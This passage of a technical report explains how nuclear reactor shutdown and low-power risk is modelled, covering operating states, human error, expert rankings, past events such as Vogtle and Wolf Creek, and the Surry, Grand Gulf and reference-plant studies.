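Next, analysts identify what could disturb the plant in each state. A loss of offsite power can happen in any of them. A loss of main feedwater matters only while the steam generators are removing the heat. Once RHR takes over, analysts add events that don't exist at power, such as RHR failing or coolant escaping through its pipework. Draining and refilling also give people more chances to cause an event. The panel changed "operator-initiated events" to "human-initiated events" on its forms because maintenance staff can start an accident too.

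Event frequencies are harder to find than the events themselves. Wakefield reports that past shutdown models mostly adapted their equipment data from operation at power, with little justification. Old data can also exaggerate a risk. For example, Grobbelaar and colleagues report that losses of decay heat removal have become much less frequent since the early 1990s.

At many American plants, analysts built the first shutdown event trees by adapting the full-power ones. A copied tree may include responses that are unavailable during shutdown. At power, signals from the protection system can start emergency pumps automatically. Some of these signals are unavailable during an outage, so Grobbelaar and colleagues advise checking each one against the rules for each state. One group of signals works only at power and in hot shutdown. In the other states, the branch "pump starts automatically" has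 to become "someone notices the problem and starts the pump", which has a different probability of failure and depends on how much time there is.

### Success criteria and time to boiling

A success criterion is the minimum that has to work for the core to stay safe, such as one of two RHR pumps. It depends on the physical arrangement of the plant. In some Westinghouse reactors, the structures above the fuel leave only small openings between the vessel and the cavity above it. While these structures are in place, the core behaves as though the large volume of water in a full cavity were not there. A model that relied on natural circulation through the cavity would therefore count some accidents as successes.

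Procedures can also change a criterion. The original Borssele model treated a vessel with open vents like one with its lid off, which was reasonable as long as the vents stayed open. Later procedures required the crew to close the vents if RHR failed, so the updated model has to account for whether they are open or closed.

The time available comes from a heat balance. If cooling stops, the water reaches boiling point after

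t = M c ΔT / Q

where M is the mass of water around the core, c is its specific heat, ΔT is the temperature rise needed and Q is the decay heat. As an illustration, take 80 tonnes of water at 50°C and a decay heat of 14 megawatts, a plausible figure for a large reactor several days after shutdown. The water can absorb about 16.8 billion joules before it boils, which takes 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. After refuelling, with a decay heat of perhaps 5 megawatts, the same water would last 56 minutes. This is why states 6 and 10 are separate, although the water level is the same in both.

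The core is not damaged until the water boils down to the fuel, but steam can carry radioactive material out of an open containment, so the time to boiling also matters for a Level 2 analysis. At the reference plant, water can boil about 20 minutes after cooling fails in early mid-loop operation, while closing the containment's large equipment hatch takes about 25 minutes. Operators normally keep the hatch shut at mid-loop. They may open it when necessary if staff stay beside it and can close it before the water boils.

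The NRC's experts assumed the hatch was closed in this state because it usually is. They did not evaluate an open hatch, although the plant allows it and its danger was already apparent from two numbers in their report.

Analysts also have to decide when an accident is over. Some ways of cooling a shut-down core work only until a tank of water runs out, so the plant isn't stable until residual heat removal (RHR) is working again. The experts noted that recovery data cover the first four to eight hours, but recovery in some states could take more than 48 hours.

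### Equipment out for maintenance

A full-power model typically gives each pump a small probability of being out for repair and treats the repairs of different pumps as largely independent. During an outage, however, planners take equipment out of service deliberately and in a particular order. Suppose each of two cooling trains (complete sets of pumps and pipes) is out of service for 40% of an outage. Treating these absences as independent would imply that both are out 16% of the time, but the correct figure is zero if the plant's rules forbid taking out both at once.

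The model can also underestimate how long equipment is unavailable at the same time. If planners schedule work on a pump at the same time as work on the diesel generator that supplies the other pump, and each job takes up 40% of the outage, the plant lacks both for 40% of the outage, not the 16% expected if the jobs were scheduled independently. The model therefore needs to include the combinations planners use. Grobbelaar and colleagues recommend checking its list of forbidden combinations against current outage practice.

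Besides taking pumps out of service, maintenance workers may prop open fire doors and flood barriers, or remove the supports that hold pipes in place during an earthquake. The experts found little information about how often plants do this or how quickly they can restore the barriers.

### Human error

People do more of the work during an outage and cause more of the accidents. According to the NRC, a 1994 study of operating experience found that the main kind of human error during low power and shutdown was the error of commission, in which someone takes a wrong action, such as opening the wrong valve, rather than omitting a necessary one. The methods then available for estimating human error did not cover such errors comprehensively.

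The panel listed further difficulties. Several jobs go on at once, and testing sets off alarms unrelated to an accident. A mistake in one state can go unnoticed until a later one. The time available to respond ranges from minutes to days, and it is unclear how much lower the probability of failure should be when a crew has two days instead of two hours.

Crews also have to reason more about what is happening during shutdown. At power, they start their response to an emergency with a written diagnostic procedure. Borssele has one for shutdown too, but in 2014 Grobbelaar and colleagues knew of no other plant that did. The reference plant has written instructions for a loss of RHR, but its crews would still have to make more decisions than at power about which procedure applies, sometimes with fewer working instruments.

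Dependence between errors matters most when the people who cause an event must also correct it. A crew that trusts a faulty gauge, and so lowers the water too far, may still trust the gauge when the pumps begin to fail. Multiplying the probabilities of the two mistakes as if they were independent would underestimate the risk.

### Adding up the states and the transitions

Each state now has its own initiating events, event trees and failure probabilities. Its share of the year, fₛ in the earlier sum, comes from the frequency and length of the outages:

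fₛ = Σₒ nₒ dₒₛ / 8,760

Here nₒ is the number of outages of type o per year, and dₒₛ is the number of hours each one spends in state s. A plant that refuels every 18 months and spends 60 hours in state 6 each time averages 40 hours a year there, or about 0.46% of the year.

The sum assumes that risk builds up with time spent in a state, which suits events like a loss of offsite power. Other accidents result from moving between states and are no more likely if the plant then stays put for a week. They need a transition term, added to the earlier sum:

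R = R₀ + Σₖ nₖ qₖ

where R₀ is the earlier sum over states and hazards, nₖ is the number of transitions of type k per year and qₖ is the probability that one of them leads to damage.

Entering mid-loop is the standard example. The crew drains coolant until the level is about halfway up the main pipes that supply the RHR pumps. If the level drops too far, a vortex can form and carry air into the pumps. According to the NRC's panel, this air can impair the pumps and make the level indication wrong. Draining too far can therefore disable the cooling and also make it harder for the crew to tell that a low level is the cause.

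Suppose the hypothetical reactor drains to mid-loop twice in each refuelling outage, every 18 months, and once more every ten years for maintenance, an average of 1.43 transitions a year. If the crew drains too far once in 1,000 attempts, and fails to restore cooling in time in one of 1,000 such cases, qₖ is 10⁻⁶ and the term is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. This adds about 9% to the earlier total of 1.66 × 10⁻⁵. But if the misleading gauge raises the chance of failing to restore cooling in time to one in 100, the term becomes 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, almost as large as the rest of the plant's risk.

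The separate term can also change a decision. If the operator replaces one drained week with two half-weeks, the time spent drained stays the same, but the number of drainings doubles.

The trial-use standard deals with this by distinguishing "demand-based" initiating events, which an action triggers, from "time-based" ones. Wakefield quotes a requirement that analysts consider giving the brief period of the action its own state. Otherwise they would average the risk of a few hours over a longer state and might assume the wrong water level or decay heat at the moment of the mistake. Either approach works, as long as analysts don't count the same over-draining twice.

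### An average year or today's plant

This calculation gives a time average for a typical year, which analysts reconstruct from the plant's history. Grobbelaar and colleagues suggest reviewing the previous five to ten years, because outages have become shorter and less frequent, making older averages out of date.

Configuration risk management instead estimates how risky the plant is in its present or planned condition. Planners enter the equipment that is actually out of service and take the length of each state from the outage schedule. Suppose the hypothetical reactor is about to spend its drained week with one diesel generator disassembled, which triples the usual risk. That week then contributes about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, as much as an average year, so the planners may move the diesel work to another week. A time-average model would not show this increase, because it assigns the diesel a small,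 constant probability of being unavailable.

Many American plants manage outages with qualitative models, which rate how well the plant can perform each safety function but don't calculate a frequency. They are quick to use, but Wakefield reports that it's unclear how to combine the separate ratings into one conclusion about risk.

Even a good model of a plant as it is today doesn't give the total risk of shutdown. In *Development of a Low-Power and Shutdown Risk Assessment Program* (1999), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards argued that regulation needs the risk from all of a plant's future shutdowns. Over its lifetime, a plant may pass through hundreds of short-lived configurations, each different enough to require its own initiating events and operator actions. Because nobody can know these configurations in advance, the committee concluded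 that analysts would have to represent them with likely ones, chosen according to how long equipment across the industry is typically out of service. This would require a large new database of how often equipment is unavailable, for how long and in what combinations.

The proposal is sensible, but a sample weighted by time will seldom include a configuration that lasts only a few hours. If such a configuration takes up 1% of an outage and is 200 times as dangerous as the rest, it accounts for about two-thirds of the outage's risk, and a model built only from typical configurations could leave it out. Analysts would need to search for dangerous configurations as well as likely ones. Industry averages could also hide an unusual practice at one plant.

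### What the trial-use standard requires

ANS/ASME 58.22 mainly covers time-average models, with separate parts for modelling a specific outage and for qualitative assessment. It specifies what an analysis must achieve and leaves the method to the analyst. The quantitative requirements cover core damage frequency and large early release frequency, and only for fuel inside the reactor vessel. Despite its title, the standard is mostly about shutdown, because full-power models were eventually judged to represent low power better.

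The hazards include equipment failures, internal floods, earthquakes, high winds and external floods. Sabotage is excluded, as in the full-power standard. Internal fires are also excluded, because the writing group decided that the many changing states would make the analysis too complex. This is a large omission, since the NRC notes that maintenance makes fires more likely during shutdown, and its panel considered vulnerability to fire an important contributor to risk in most states.

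The American Nuclear Society published the standard so that users could test it. In the foreword, the project team wrote that it believed existing methods and data, with modest research, would be enough to meet the requirements. The trials only partly supported this. By September 2018, the writing group had received 130 comments. Testers had particular trouble with human errors that start an accident, because they found no accepted method for estimating them and little public data. Owners of boiling-water reactors asked for alternative ways to define operating states.

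The writing group had also asked testers whether analysts could drop a whole hazard, such as earthquakes, from a state because the state is short. If so, dividing an outage into many short states could hide the earthquake risk, just as splitting a fire risk among rooms did in the earlier example.

### How experts ranked the states

The reference-plant team faced 168 combinations of 21 states, four groups of hazards (internal events, fires, internal floods and earthquakes) and two outcomes (core damage and a release from a damaged core). The NRC considered it impractical to analyse them all and asked Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to run a formal ranking by experts. The seven panellists included specialists in shutdown PRA, an outage manager and a retired senior operator. They filled in their forms separately, met for three days in February 2017 and then revised their answers. The organisers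 wanted the range of expert opinion and did not press for consensus.

For core damage, the panel used four main criteria, each with two parts:

- keeping enough water in the reactor (the water level, and the systems that can add more);
- removing heat (the heat load, and the cooling systems available);
- keeping the coolant circuit intact (its isolation, and its ability to relieve pressure);
- the hazard itself (for internal events, human actions and equipment failures; for the others, the hazard's frequency and the plant's vulnerability to it).

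For releases, the panel added containment, divided into the ability to close it and the systems that trap radioactive material.

The experts compared the criteria in pairs, on a five-step scale from "equally" to "exceptionally" more important, and the organisers converted the answers into weights. Each expert then rated every state as high, medium or low on every part. A state's score was the weighted sum of these ratings. For core damage, the combined scores were roughly as follows.

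| Score | States |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Draining before refuelling (5B); mid-loop before refuelling (6); mid-loop in a maintenance outage |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Filling the cavity (7); draining after refuelling (9); mid-loop after refuelling (10) |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Pressuriser full of water (5A), except for earthquakes |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Final cooldown (4, both versions); unloading and loading fuel (8E, 8L); refilling (11) |
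| Lower | Most of the cooldown and heat-up, and low power |

Among the maintenance outages, the one with draining ranked highest because it includes several of the highest-scoring states. The scores also suggested modelling more states than mid-loop. An NRC study of the Surry plant in the 1990s had analysed only the mid-loop states in detail, but the panel scored draining to just below the flange about as high. Filling the cavity scored high even though the water is rising, because the fuel is still hot and only one RHR pump is running.

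These scores set priorities for modelling and are not estimates of risk, so a score of 0.8 does not mean a state is twice as dangerous as one with 0.4. At least four of the seven experts gave the same rating in 85% of cases, and at least five did in about 65%. They agreed well on the isolation of the coolant circuit but much less on human-initiated events, fires, floods and earthquakes, for which they had few published studies. Most rated their own knowledge of earthquakes during shutdown as low. Their agreement about drained states may partly reflect a shared habit of thought, since earlier research had also concentrated on those states, but it also has a physical basis because low water and high decay heat shorten the time to boiling.

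One panel member proposed adding high winds, especially hurricanes, but the organisers ruled them out of scope because the panel had little experience of assessing them. Hurricanes are difficult to model using separate states because operators may shut a reactor down when one is approaching. The plant is then more likely to be shut down during a hurricane than at other times, so multiplying the fraction of the year it spends shut down by the average frequency of hurricanes would underestimate the risk. The panel also did not know whether it was safer to keep the reactor hot during the storm, with the steam generators removing the heat, or to cool it down and rely on RHR.

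## How much risk low-power, shutdown and transition states carry

The expert panel ranked the operating states but did not estimate how much each one adds to a plant's yearly risk. For those estimates, analysts have records of outage problems and a few studies that modelled outages in detail. *Proposed Staff Plan for Low Power and Shutdown Risk Analysis Research* (Travers, 2000) gave the NRC's commissioners a staff review of both.

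### Vogtle and Wolf Creek

On 20 March 1990, the Vogtle plant in Georgia was 24 days into a 44-day refuelling outage. The coolant was at mid-loop, one train of the residual heat removal (RHR) system was cooling the core, and one of the two diesel generators was out for maintenance. A truck driver backed into a pole supporting the offsite power line, and the plant lost offsite power.

The remaining diesel started, ran for about 80 seconds, then tripped and locked itself out, as it was designed to do under certain conditions. The operators did not expect this and spent 18 minutes responding. They restarted the diesel, but it tripped again after 70 seconds, and they spent another 15 minutes looking for the cause without finding it. Thirty-six minutes after the loss of power, they used the manual emergency start, and the diesel ran until offsite power returned, about three hours after the event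 began.

Apart from those two short runs, nothing cooled the core for 36 minutes, and the water warmed from 90°F to 136°F (32°C to 58°C). At that rate it would have boiled in roughly another hour. The crew had that long because the fuel had been losing heat for more than three weeks. Early in an outage at the reference plant in the previous section, water can boil 20 minutes after cooling fails, so a third attempt after 36 minutes would have come too late.

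The Wolf Creek event in Kansas happened on 17 September 1994, at the start of an outage, while the crew was still cooling the plant down. Operators opened valves in the RHR system without realising that this connected the reactor coolant to the refuelling water storage tank, and coolant rushed into the tank. A supervising operator from the relief crew recognised the path and told a colleague to close a valve, which stopped the loss after about a minute.

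If the leak had continued, steam would have entered the line that supplies water to the emergency cooling pumps. All the pumps would then have failed if started, and the core would have been uncovered in about 30 minutes. This is an unusually direct form of common-cause failure, because the leak would have disabled the pumps needed to replace the lost water.

NRC staff estimated a conditional core damage probability of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for potentially significant shutdown events as a group. This is the probability that the remaining defences would also have failed, given that the event had happened, and is the p in the formula λp from the first section. If a reactor had one event at the upper end of this range every 50 years, such events would contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year to its core damage frequency (CDF).

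Travers's staff also listed 20 shutdown events from 1998 and early 1999. Most had minor consequences, but two closely resemble the invented examples in earlier sections. At the FitzPatrick plant, workers were replacing a temporary part of a water-level gauge when the reading rose, although the water level had not. The operators responded by draining faster, and the plant lost about 14,000 gallons (53,000 litres) of coolant. At Washington Nuclear Plant Unit 2, water from the fire-protection pipes flooded a pump room through an improperly fastened watertight door, then reached a second pump room because a drain valve failed to close. Two RHR trains remained available, but the flood was larger than the plant's design allowed for.

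These records show that the initiating events in a shutdown model do occur. They are weaker evidence of how often such events would lead to core damage, because the staff's conditional probabilities come from the same kind of modelling as a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

### Grand Gulf and the hourly rate

In 1989, partly in response to Chernobyl, the NRC commissioned studies of two reactors. Sandia National Laboratories analysed Grand Gulf, a boiling-water reactor in Mississippi, and Brookhaven National Laboratory analysed Surry Unit 1, a pressurised-water reactor in Virginia. Each team first screened all the operating states coarsely, rating possible accidents as high, medium or low in frequency, and then modelled the most worrying states in detail.

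At Grand Gulf, the detailed analysis covered cold shutdown during a refuelling outage, which takes up 3.1% of an average year, or about 11 days. The Sandia team estimated a CDF of 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour in that state. Converted to a calendar year, this gives:

7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour × 8,760 hours × 0.031 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The corresponding figure for full power was 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The staff noted that this assumes the plant runs all year, when it actually runs closer to 80% of the time. With that correction, power operation contributes about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, so 11 days of cold shutdown carry more than half as much risk of core damage as all the time at power.

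| Measure | Grand Gulf, cold shutdown | Grand Gulf, full power | Surry, mid-loop | Surry, full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDF per hour in the state | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| CDF per calendar year | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Expected early deaths per year | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Expected cancer deaths per year | 4 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻³ |

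The figures cover internal events only, without fires and floods. Without the factor of 0.031, the CDF for cold shutdown would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, fifteen times the full-power figure. That would be the risk of a reactor that spent a whole year in the average conditions of those 11 days, which no reactor could do. Its decay heat would keep falling, giving the crew more time to respond to a fault. Workers would finish maintenance and return equipment to service. The radioactive material in the core would decay, so an accident would do less harm.

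The risk per hour is still useful for deciding which hours of an outage to shorten or protect. An hour of cold shutdown at Grand Gulf was about 14 times as risky as an hour at power. The core gave off less heat, but the crew had less equipment to work with and more complicated tasks.

Core damage during cold shutdown would also do more harm than core damage at power. In the most likely accidents, the containment is open, its sprays are unavailable and the molten core breaks through the reactor vessel. The radioactive material bypasses the suppression pool, a large body of water that would otherwise trap much of it. The expected number of cancer deaths was therefore higher than at power, although core damage was less frequent.

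### Surry and mid-loop operation

The Brookhaven team modelled three states in detail, all of them at mid-loop. Chu and Pratt, in *Risk Contribution from Low Power and Shutdown of a Pressurized Water Reactor*, give the results for internal events:

| Mid-loop state | Fraction of year | CDF per calendar year | Part due to over-draining | CDF per year spent in the state, without over-draining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
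| Before refuelling | 0.0163 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| After refuelling | 0.0152 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Maintenance outage | 0.0349 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All three | 0.0664 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The NRC staff review gives the second time fraction as 0.152. This must be a misprint, because it would put Surry at mid-loop for a fifth of the year and raise the total CDF to about 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. Chu and Pratt's value of 0.0152 fits the published totals.

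Over-draining has its own column because it is a transition risk. It accounts for a tenth of the total. The team estimated that each entry into mid-loop had a 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ chance of causing core damage through over-draining, which implies about two entries a year.

Mid-loop operation took up 6.6% of the year and contributed about an eighth as much to core damage frequency (CDF) as power operation. The core damage rate fell sharply as the fuel cooled, so the team divided the time after shutdown into four windows. For mid-loop before refuelling, the rate was about 1 × 10⁻³ per year in the first window, from 13 to 75 hours after shutdown. After 768 hours it was 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, about 50 times lower. Chu and Pratt say the estimates could have been ten times as high without these windows, because the analysts would have had to assume early decay heat throughout.

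In each of the first three windows, mid-loop was riskier in a refuelling outage than in a maintenance outage, because workers were more likely to have closed off the steam generators, where steam could otherwise condense and run back to the core. Yet the average rate was slightly higher in maintenance outages, because the plant tended to reach mid-loop sooner after shutdown. Shortening an outage can also raise the average rate. It reduces the hours at mid-loop but may move them into the most dangerous window.

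*Evaluation of Potential Severe Accidents During Low Power and Shutdown Operations* (Jo, Lin and colleagues, 1995) estimated that the expected radiation dose to the population within 1,000 miles was about the same for mid-loop as for full power, although core damage was about ten times less frequent during mid-loop. The main reason was that the containment would probably be open or unable to hold pressure. If the operators misdiagnosed the accident, they were unlikely to close the containment in time. Radiation just outside it could also prevent workers from taking action there.

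The table above shows a cancer-death figure for mid-loop four times that for full power, but most of this difference arises because the mid-loop study used a newer estimate of how many cancers a given dose causes, about three times the one in the full-power study. Early deaths were much less likely than at power because they depend mainly on short-lived iodine and tellurium, which largely decay in the days after shutdown. Jo and colleagues describe this reduction as more than a factor of 100, but the mean numbers of early deaths they report differ by a factor of about 40.

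### Fires, floods and earthquakes at the two plants

Including fires changed the result at Surry substantially. Chu and Pratt's estimates of the core damage frequency from fires at mid-loop add up to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per year, three and a half times the figure for internal events. The fire total was comparable to the fire risk at power, even though the plant spent far less time at mid-loop.

The cause was the plant's layout. Cables for both sets of emergency equipment ran close together in the emergency switchgear room and in a cable tunnel, so one fire could disable nearly everything needed to cool the core at mid-loop. At power, a single fire could do this in fewer places. After excluding fires connected with construction, the team did not find that fires were more frequent during shutdown. Maintenance made some kinds of fire more likely, but other equipment was switched off, and more people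 were around to notice smoke.

Surry's flood risk also depended on one unusual feature, a raised canal that supplies the plant's cooling water by gravity. If a large pipe burst in the turbine building, stopping the pumps would not stop the flow, and water could spill over two-foot barriers into the emergency switchgear rooms of both units. Floods of this kind made up about 85% of the flood risk.

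Earthquakes contributed little to the risk because Surry stands in one of the least seismically active parts of the United States and its equipment is stronger than the design required. The team calculated that the earthquake risk would be 1.8 times as high at the Zion site in Illinois and ten times as high at the Pilgrim site in Massachusetts.

At Grand Gulf, fires, floods and earthquakes each contributed at most one-thirtieth as much risk as the other internal events. Its designers had separated the trains of safety equipment well, and the site is seismically quiet. Fire risk was negligible there, although fire was the main risk in the shutdown states analysed at the other plant. An analyst would have to trace the cables at a third plant to find out whether fire is a major risk there.

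### How far to trust the estimates

Jo and colleagues give the Surry team's uncertainty ranges for internal events. For mid-loop, the mean CDF was 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, with 90% of the distribution between 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. The 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ in the table comes from a single calculation with fixed inputs. For full power, the mean was 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, with a 90% range of 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The mid-loop range spans a factor of 60 and the full-power range a factor of about ten, and the two overlap. Internal events at Surry therefore probably caused less core damage risk at mid-loop than at full power, but the ranges are too wide to conclude that the true ratio was close to eight or ten.

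Operator error was the leading cause of core damage in the model and the input the team knew least about. The plant had few written procedures for accidents during shutdown. Surry's staff also fixed weaknesses as the analysts reported them, so the team had to pick a cutoff and used the procedures in force in April 1993. Its data on how long each operating state lasted came from 1985 to 1989. The results should therefore not be used as an estimate for Surry today.

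Neither study gives the total risk from shutdown. The Surry team chose mid-loop because screening had identified it as one of the more vulnerable states, and they expected the others to carry less risk. Screening states by how dangerous they look can miss a state that is only moderately dangerous but lasts much longer.

### The reference plant, thirty years later

The draft volume *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* by Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (September 2025) covers a much wider set of states for the NRC's two-unit reference plant. Its estimated frequency of core damage from internal events during shutdown is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year for one reactor, based on the plant as it was in 2012. The estimate falls to 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ with FLEX, the portable pumps, generators and procedures that American plants added after Fukushima.

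The two states that contribute most are unloading the old fuel and loading the new, rather than the drained states. Together they account for about 45% of the 2012 total. The cavity above the reactor vessel is full of water during both, and an accident would develop slowly. But both states last a long time, and maintenance takes much of the backup equipment out of service.

| Operating state | CDF per year, 2012 plant | Reduction with FLEX | Implied CDF per year with FLEX |
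|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity flooded, before refuelling (8E) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 58% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Cavity flooded, after refuelling (8L) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 59% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pressuriser full of water (5A) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 56% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mid-loop before refuelling (6) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Draining the coolant (5B) | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 42% | 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mid-loop after refuelling (10) | 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 28% | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
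| All other states | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | | 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 12.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 49% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last column applies the published percentage reductions to the 2012 values. The draft's frequencies for individual states with FLEX appear to include only losses of offsite power, since they total 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 6.3 × 10⁻⁶. The draft's 24% share for the flooded states with FLEX seems to repeat this error. The published reductions imply a share of about 38%, and mid-loop before refuelling becomes the largest single contributor when they are applied.

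FLEX has such uneven effects because it mainly helps when a plant loses all its alternating-current power. Loss of offsite power caused nearly 70% of the 2012 total. At mid-loop, the main problem is that the crew may drain too far and have little time to recognise and correct the mistake, which portable generators do not help with. Delaying mid-loop until later in the outage, or until the fuel is out of the reactor, would help but could make the outage longer.

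The estimated benefit of FLEX does not depend much on how reliable it is. Wood and colleagues gave it a 30% chance of failure, based on judgement. Raising this to 50%, along with the failure probability of a related backup measure, gives a CDF of 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, and assuming both always work gives 4.3 × 10⁻⁶.

In the panel's ranking, the flooded states scored 0.5 to 0.6, well below mid-loop. The panel's criteria covered conditions within a state but not how long it lasted, so the scores were closer to an hourly rate of risk than to a yearly contribution. The detailed study included the hours spent in each state and produced a different order.

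The high contribution of the flooded states to risk may partly reflect a modelling choice. Wood and colleagues assumed that workers would restore offsite power much as they would when the reactor is at power. The panel had pointed out that recovery data cover only the first four to eight hours, whereas some shutdown accidents take days. If workers are likely to restore power in the additional time, the model overstates the risk of states in which accidents develop slowly. The finding that backup power is limited is firmer. In some states, including both flooded ones and the one with a full pressuriser, only one train of emergency power is available, so a single failed component can matter more than a common cause that disables two components.

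Over-draining at the reference plant gives a rough check on the Surry model. Wood and colleagues estimate that the crew drains too far in about four of every 1,000 entries into mid-loop. About one in 2,000 of these mistakes leads to core damage before refuelling, and about one in 9,000 afterwards, when the fuel is cooler. Averaged over both periods, each entry carries a core damage risk from over-draining of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, between five and six times the Surry estimate. The plants and procedures differ, but one would also expect a gap this large when the result depends so heavily on estimates of human error.

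About half of the core damage accidents in the 2012 model lead to a large release, though only 4% lead to one early enough to threaten prompt deaths. The estimated risks to individuals are well below the NRC's safety goals. The analysts assumed that accidents continued for seven days with few attempts at recovery. If workers ended them after about two days, the share leading to a large release would fall from half to roughly a third.

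The 2012 total is about a quarter of the median CDF for American reactors at power, which the first section gave as 5 × 10⁻⁵. The comparison is rough because the median includes fires, floods and earthquakes and the shutdown figure does not. The NRC intended the project to be full-scope, and the project did cover other hazards at power, but Wood and colleagues state in a footnote that it calculated shutdown risk only from internal events.

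The two earlier studies do little to fill this gap. If the ratio of fire risk to internal-event risk at the reference plant were the same as at Surry, fires would add more than 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year and be by far the largest part of the plant's shutdown risk. With Grand Gulf's ratio, they would add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is negligible.

### Short peaks within an outage

Plant owners presented some of their own estimates at an NRC workshop in April 1999. Travers's staff reported that the risk of a refuelling outage at South Texas was about 4 × 10⁻⁵, similar to the plant's risk at power. At River Bend, a 21-day outage could carry as much risk as a year at power. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, estimated the risk of a typical outage at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year for a pressurised-water reactor and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for a boiling-water reactor. Reactor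 type cannot fully explain the difference, since River Bend is also a boiling-water reactor. The staff found that studies from other countries also identified parts of low-power and shutdown operation as significant contributors to CDF. They did not check the methods behind any of these results.

EPRI also found that about 85% of the average core damage risk of a typical outage comes from peaks, which are usually short. Human errors during the peaks accounted for more than half of the average risk. If the peaks took up a tenth of the outage, the hourly risk during them would be about 50 times the hourly risk during the rest. Decay heat alone can cause such a peak, as in Surry's first time window, and low water or missing equipment can make it higher.

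This seems at odds with the reference plant, where two long states account for nearly half the risk. Both results can be true. The flooded states may contain short periods when an unlucky combination of equipment is out of service, and a time-average model spreads the risk from those periods over the whole state. Or the plants may differ, since EPRI's figure describes a typical outage and the reference-plant study describes one site. What an outage manager should do depends on the explanation. Scheduling two maintenance jobs at different times can remove a peak caused by their overlap, but if the risk is spread evenly over several weeks, the manager has to shorten the state or keep more equipment in service throughout.

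### Shutting down to make repairs

When safety equipment breaks at power, shutting the plant down can look like the cautious choice. But the shutdown itself carries a risk, and the broken equipment may be what the plant needs to get through it. Suppose the plant has a core damage risk of rₚ per hour if it runs with the fault and rₛ per hour once it has settled into shutdown, and that the process of shutting down adds a single risk of q. For a repair lasting t hours, the two choices compare as follows:

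risk of running = rₚt

risk of shutting down = q + rₛt

Shutting down is safer only if the repair takes longer than q / (rₚ − rₛ). With invented values of 10⁻⁷ for rₚ, 2 × 10⁻⁸ for rₛ and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for q, that threshold is 50 hours. For a 24-hour repair, shutting down would be nearly twice as risky as running. If rₛ is greater than rₚ, shutting down is riskier however long the repair takes.

Two NRC studies, which Travers's staff summarised, made this comparison in detail. The first, NUREG/CR-5995, examined a boiling-water reactor. Shutting down remained the riskier choice for about two days with one failure in the RHR system, about six days with two RHR failures, and at least three days with failures in the standby service water system, which cools other safety equipment. Service water failures were riskier than RHR failures whichever choice the operators made, because several other systems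 depend on that water.

The second study, NUREG/CR-6502, covered the auxiliary feedwater systems of four pressurised-water reactors. For a 24-hour repair, shutting down was 4 to 300 times as risky as continuing to run, depending on how many parts of the system had failed at the start.

The risk of shutting down peaked twice. The first peak came immediately after shutdown, when decay heat was highest and the steam generators would soon dry out if the plant lost feedwater or offsite power. The risk then fell as the fuel cooled. It rose again when the crew switched from the steam generators to residual heat removal (RHR), because the RHR pumps might fail to start or high-pressure coolant might break through into the low-pressure pipework. Continuing to run the plant carried a steady extra risk until the repair was complete.

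Industry studies found a smaller difference between the two choices, which carried comparable risk. Even so, a model of power operation alone would show only the benefit of shutting down, because it would not cover anything that happens after the plant leaves full power.

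## Bounding a mode's risk or forbidding the mode

The NRC's commissioners ordered the reference-plant study in September 2011. When Wood and colleagues published their overview of its shutdown results fourteen years later, the study was still a draft and covered no fires, floods or earthquakes during outages. Few plant owners could wait that long for a model. With less work, they can either show that a mode's risk stays below some figure, without calculating its exact value, or keep the plant out of that mode.

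### Four kinds of analysis

A realistic analysis uses the best estimate of every input and describes how uncertain the result is. A conservative analysis uses pessimistic values for some inputs, which the Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British industry guide, calls "being on the safe side". A bounding analysis makes the stronger claim that no case in a stated set is worse than the result. A representative analysis uses one typical case to stand for a group, so some cases in the group will be worse.

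The heat balance from the section on operating states shows the difference. These invented figures give the time until water boils if cooling fails at mid-loop.

| Analysis | Water | Starting temperature | Decay heat | Time to boiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, early in the outage | 80 tonnes | 50°C | 14 MW | 20 minutes |
| Conservative, early in the outage | 70 tonnes | 55°C | 14 MW | 16 minutes |
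| Bounding | 60 tonnes | 60°C | 20 MW | 8 minutes |
| Representative of the whole outage | 80 tonnes | 50°C | 10 MW | 28 minutes |

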